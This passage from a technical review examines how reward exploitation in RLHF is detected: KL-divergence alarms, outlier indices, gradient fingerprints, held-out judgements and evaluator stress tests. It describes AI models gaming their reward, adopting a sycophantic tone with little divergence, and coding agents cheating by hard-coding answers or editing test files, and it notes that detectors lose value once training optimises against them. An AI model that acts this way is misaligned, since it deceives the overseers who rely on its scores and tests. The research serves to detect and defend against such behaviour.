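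On prompts from a harmlessness dataset, the InfoRM policies won 64% to 70% of comparisons with policies trained on the ordinary reward model, and lost 6% to 10%. When the researchers added a KL penalty to the ordinary runs, the InfoRM policies won only 25% to 38% and lost 27% to 38%, so the penalty removed nearly all of their advantage. Keeping the ordinary policies close to the reference helped less on helpfulness prompts, where exploitation was less of a problem, and the InfoRM policies still won 62% to 71% of comparisons with the penalised policies.

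Practitioners such as Verma also treat a sharp rise in KL divergence as a warning. Such a warning can be useful even if its absence gives little reassurance. Suppose one run in five ends in serious exploitation and the warning also appears in 10% of healthy runs. The table shows the probability of exploitation with and without a warning.

| Share of exploited runs that set off the alarm | Probability of exploitation after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
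|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 5% |
| 30% | 43% | 16% |

With the weaker alarm, a warning raises the probability of exploitation from 20% to 43% and is well worth investigating, but the absence of a warning lowers it only to 16%. A reviewer who wants to treat a low divergence as evidence of safety therefore needs to know what share of exploited runs the alarm catches. The overoptimization experiments don't measure this, because they track how quality changes with divergence and don't test an alarm on a mixture of exploited and healthy runs.

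### Do the usual curves give no signal?

Bajaj takes a much more negative view. The paper defines evaluation blindness as a state in which a system is failing but its measurements look the same as a healthy system's, and no other signal reveals the difference. One example is reward exploitation in RLHF. The proxy reward rises as intended and the KL divergence stays within its limit, so in Bajaj's words the two curves together "provide no signal of this degradation". Only a judgement from outside the training loop could reveal the failure.

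The reasoning is correct for an exploit that needs little divergence and for a run in which a controller holds the divergence steady, but it is too strong as a general claim. Bajaj ran no new training and relies on a cited finding that quality falls beyond a certain KL budget while the proxy reward keeps rising. The printed reference must contain an error, because it pairs the year 2025 with a preprint number from June 2026, but the finding matches what Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in 2022.

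That finding undermines the claim it is meant to support. A team that has calibrated an alarm level can see on the divergence chart when a run is getting close to the decline. Without that calibration, the two curves are uninformative. Bajaj calls blindness structural if no use of the available signals could reveal the failure, and incidental if the team hasn't set up the right measurement. By that distinction, blindness to the average decline that Gao and colleagues measured is incidental, because a calibrated alarm level would catch the decline. Bajaj's headline statistic, that 53% of 36 public incidents triggered no alert, concerns deployed systems such as an airline's chatbot and doesn't test training curves.

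*InfoRM* reports a simulation with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model standing in for people. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score fell in the later stages of training as the divergence rose, so a calibrated chart of the divergence could pick up the problem. With the InfoRM reward model, the gold score kept improving as the divergence rose. Whether a given divergence is a bad sign can therefore depend on the reward model.

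In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the more moderate claim that tracking a model's output distribution is insufficient for detecting misalignment that emerges during training. They argue that KL divergence combines every change into one number regardless of meaning, so a policy could adopt a sycophantic tone with little effect on the total. They still list KL tracking among the detection methods, as a way to notice a large overall shift with little compute.

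As evidence, they say that severe overoptimization routinely happens under strict KL constraints, both in RLHF and in direct alignment. The best-known experiments, by Gao and colleagues on RLHF and by Rafailov and colleagues on direct alignment, don't quite show this. Most of Gao and colleagues' runs had no KL penalty, and neither study shows a severe loss of quality at a small divergence.

The arithmetic of single behaviours and the results on equal-reward exploits are better evidence for the survey's conclusion. Wang and colleagues write that a policy can exploit a low-probability feature with little divergence, but making a feature common takes the least divergence when the reference already shows it often. Raising a flattering tone from 20% of responses to 80% takes as little as 0.83 nats, while raising it to 80% from one response in a million takes at least 10.6. The survey is right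 that tracking divergence is insufficient, but Bajaj's stronger claim holds only for uncalibrated charts and for exploits that need little divergence.

### What other detectors need and catch

Several other methods look for the failures that divergence misses, at very different costs.

| Detector | What it needs | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh human or held-out judgements | New labels, or tests that training never uses | Any decline that the judges or tests can recognise |
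| Outliers in InfoRM's internal representation | A specially trained reward model, and responses from the starting model | Responses unlike the starting model's in ways that affect preferences |
| Gradient fingerprints | The model's weights, a gradient calculation for each response, and 32 inspected examples | Correct answers reached by a shortcut |
| Evaluator stress tests | Access to the reward model, and edited copies of responses | Reward for format or length instead of content |

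Held-out judgements come closest to measuring what developers care about. *EvalStop* proposes ending a training job automatically after its evaluation score falls a set number of times in a row. In simulated tests, 98% of the jobs it stopped were exploiting their reward, and it caught 99% of all the jobs that were doing so. These results depend on how clearly the simulated scores fall when exploitation begins, and real scores may be much noisier.

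The best check also depends on the task. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems that they could cheat on by hard-coding answers or editing the test files. A language model judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases of cheating, and held-out tests added very little. A held-out score can also stay steady while something else goes wrong. Bajaj cites a study by Mukund Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the variety of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

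**Outliers in a reward model.** Miao and colleagues noticed in 2024 that overoptimized responses tend to lie far from the starting model's responses in InfoRM's internal representation. Their Cluster Separation Index groups the policy's responses into clusters and finds the distance $d_i$ from each cluster's centre to the nearest response by the starting model. It then weights each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, $|C_i|$, and adds them up:

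$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\,d_i$$

In a run against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, as the outliers appeared, and stayed high. The index is a sum that grows with the number of responses, so two readings are comparable only if they come from samples of the same size. The researchers acknowledge that it reacts with some delay. It can monitor a policy trained on any reward model, but it must be computed from InfoRM's representation, because outliers in ordinary reward models were only weakly related to overoptimization.

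In a 2025 follow-up, Miao and colleagues replaced the index with the share of responses that are statistical outliers. They identify outliers by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a group relative to the group's spread in each direction. If the starting model's responses follow a multivariate normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, and the method flags any response with a p-value below 0.01. The researchers found the outlier pattern in four language models on 15 datasets. In one comparison that included the straight-line distance used by the earlier index, only Mahalanobis distance clearly separated exploited responses from normal ones.

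A threshold of 0.01 flags about 1% of normal responses by design, so an exploit in one response in a thousand would be hard to pick out among the false positives. In the validation, GPT-4 labeled exploited responses using guidelines that described excessive caution, off-target answers and wordy or repetitive text. These failures are fairly conspicuous, and a fluent answer containing a false claim might not stand out as much. More fundamentally, both measures, like KL divergence, judge what is normal by the starting model, so an exploit that was already common in that model's responses would not be an outlier.

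In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) look for differences in how a model processes its own reasoning. For each response, they calculate the small parameter change in five layers of the network that would make the response more likely, then compress it into a short vector, the fingerprint. They cluster the fingerprints into two groups. An inspector, which was a strong language model in the experiments, reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group and decides which group is exploiting the reward.

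They tested this on mathematics and programming problems whose prompts contained hints that gave the answer away, and on multiple-choice logic questions that the model could guess. For the mathematics and programming problems, they replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and counted a response as exploitation if the model then failed. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of exploits found with the share of flagged responses that were exploits. Fingerprints scored about 80% on logic and programming. TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short to see how early the model can give a rewarded answer, scored about 60% on both. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 40% on logic and 10% on programming.

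The fingerprints also detected exploitation on the mathematics problems before most responses were exploits. Their accuracy fell once exploits exceeded 90% of responses, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size. For the same reason, the method would probably have difficulty detecting an exploit that appears in one response in a thousand, which is the kind of failure it is most important to rule out before calling a model safe. The comparison also wasn't quite equal, since only the fingerprint method used inspected examples.

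Evaluator stress tests, which Wang and colleagues describe in their survey, test the reward model instead of the policy. During training, the method makes controlled edits to copies of the policy's responses, changing the formatting of some and damaging the meaning of others. If removing a response's bullet points lowers its score by 0.8, while reversing its main conclusion lowers it by only 0.1, recent gains in reward probably came from formatting. The test needs no access to the policy's internals, but it can find only weaknesses that someone has written an edit for. The survey classifies it as a detector of surface features such as format and length, and gives no detection rates.

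None of the main experiments on these methods compares them with KL divergence as a detector on the same runs. The two InfoRM papers use KL divergence as a penalty, and the first also plots it on a chart. The main comparison for gradient fingerprints is with TRACE and the reasoning monitor. We therefore don't know how many of the exploits these detectors found would also have triggered a calibrated KL alarm, or which alarm would have come first. A fair test would save checkpoints from many exploited and healthy runs, set every detector to give false alarms on 5% of the healthy runs, and compare how many exploited runs each detector catches and how early.

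Wang and colleagues also warn that any detector loses value when developers use it to stop runs or add it to the training objective, because training favours policies that the detector doesn't flag. For example, Miao and colleagues trained some of their policies with a penalty on Mahalanobis distance, which partly explains the low share of outliers in those runs. A safety claim should include at least one measure that had no influence on training or on the choice of checkpoint.

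### What to publish about divergence

Research publications already contain some of the relevant information, such as DeepSeek-R1's penalty coefficient and Lambert's divergence curve from an OLMo run. Neither would be enough for a safety claim, which also needs evidence about how the reference itself behaves. Anyone reading a system card (the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model) or a company's safety framework should check for the following before accepting an argument from closeness:

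- the exact reference model, its own safety results in the release setting, and every reset during training
- the total divergence for each response or task, by category of prompt, with the highest values as well as the mean
- the estimator, the order of the two distributions, the sampling settings, and the number of fresh responses
- the penalty coefficient, and the target if a controller held the divergence steady
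- the alarm level, how the developer calibrated it, and what investigators found each time the alarm went off
- for each named bad behaviour, its measured rate in the reference and in the released model, with upper limits, and the highest rate that the reported divergence would allow
- the results of at least one test that played no part in training or in choosing the checkpoint
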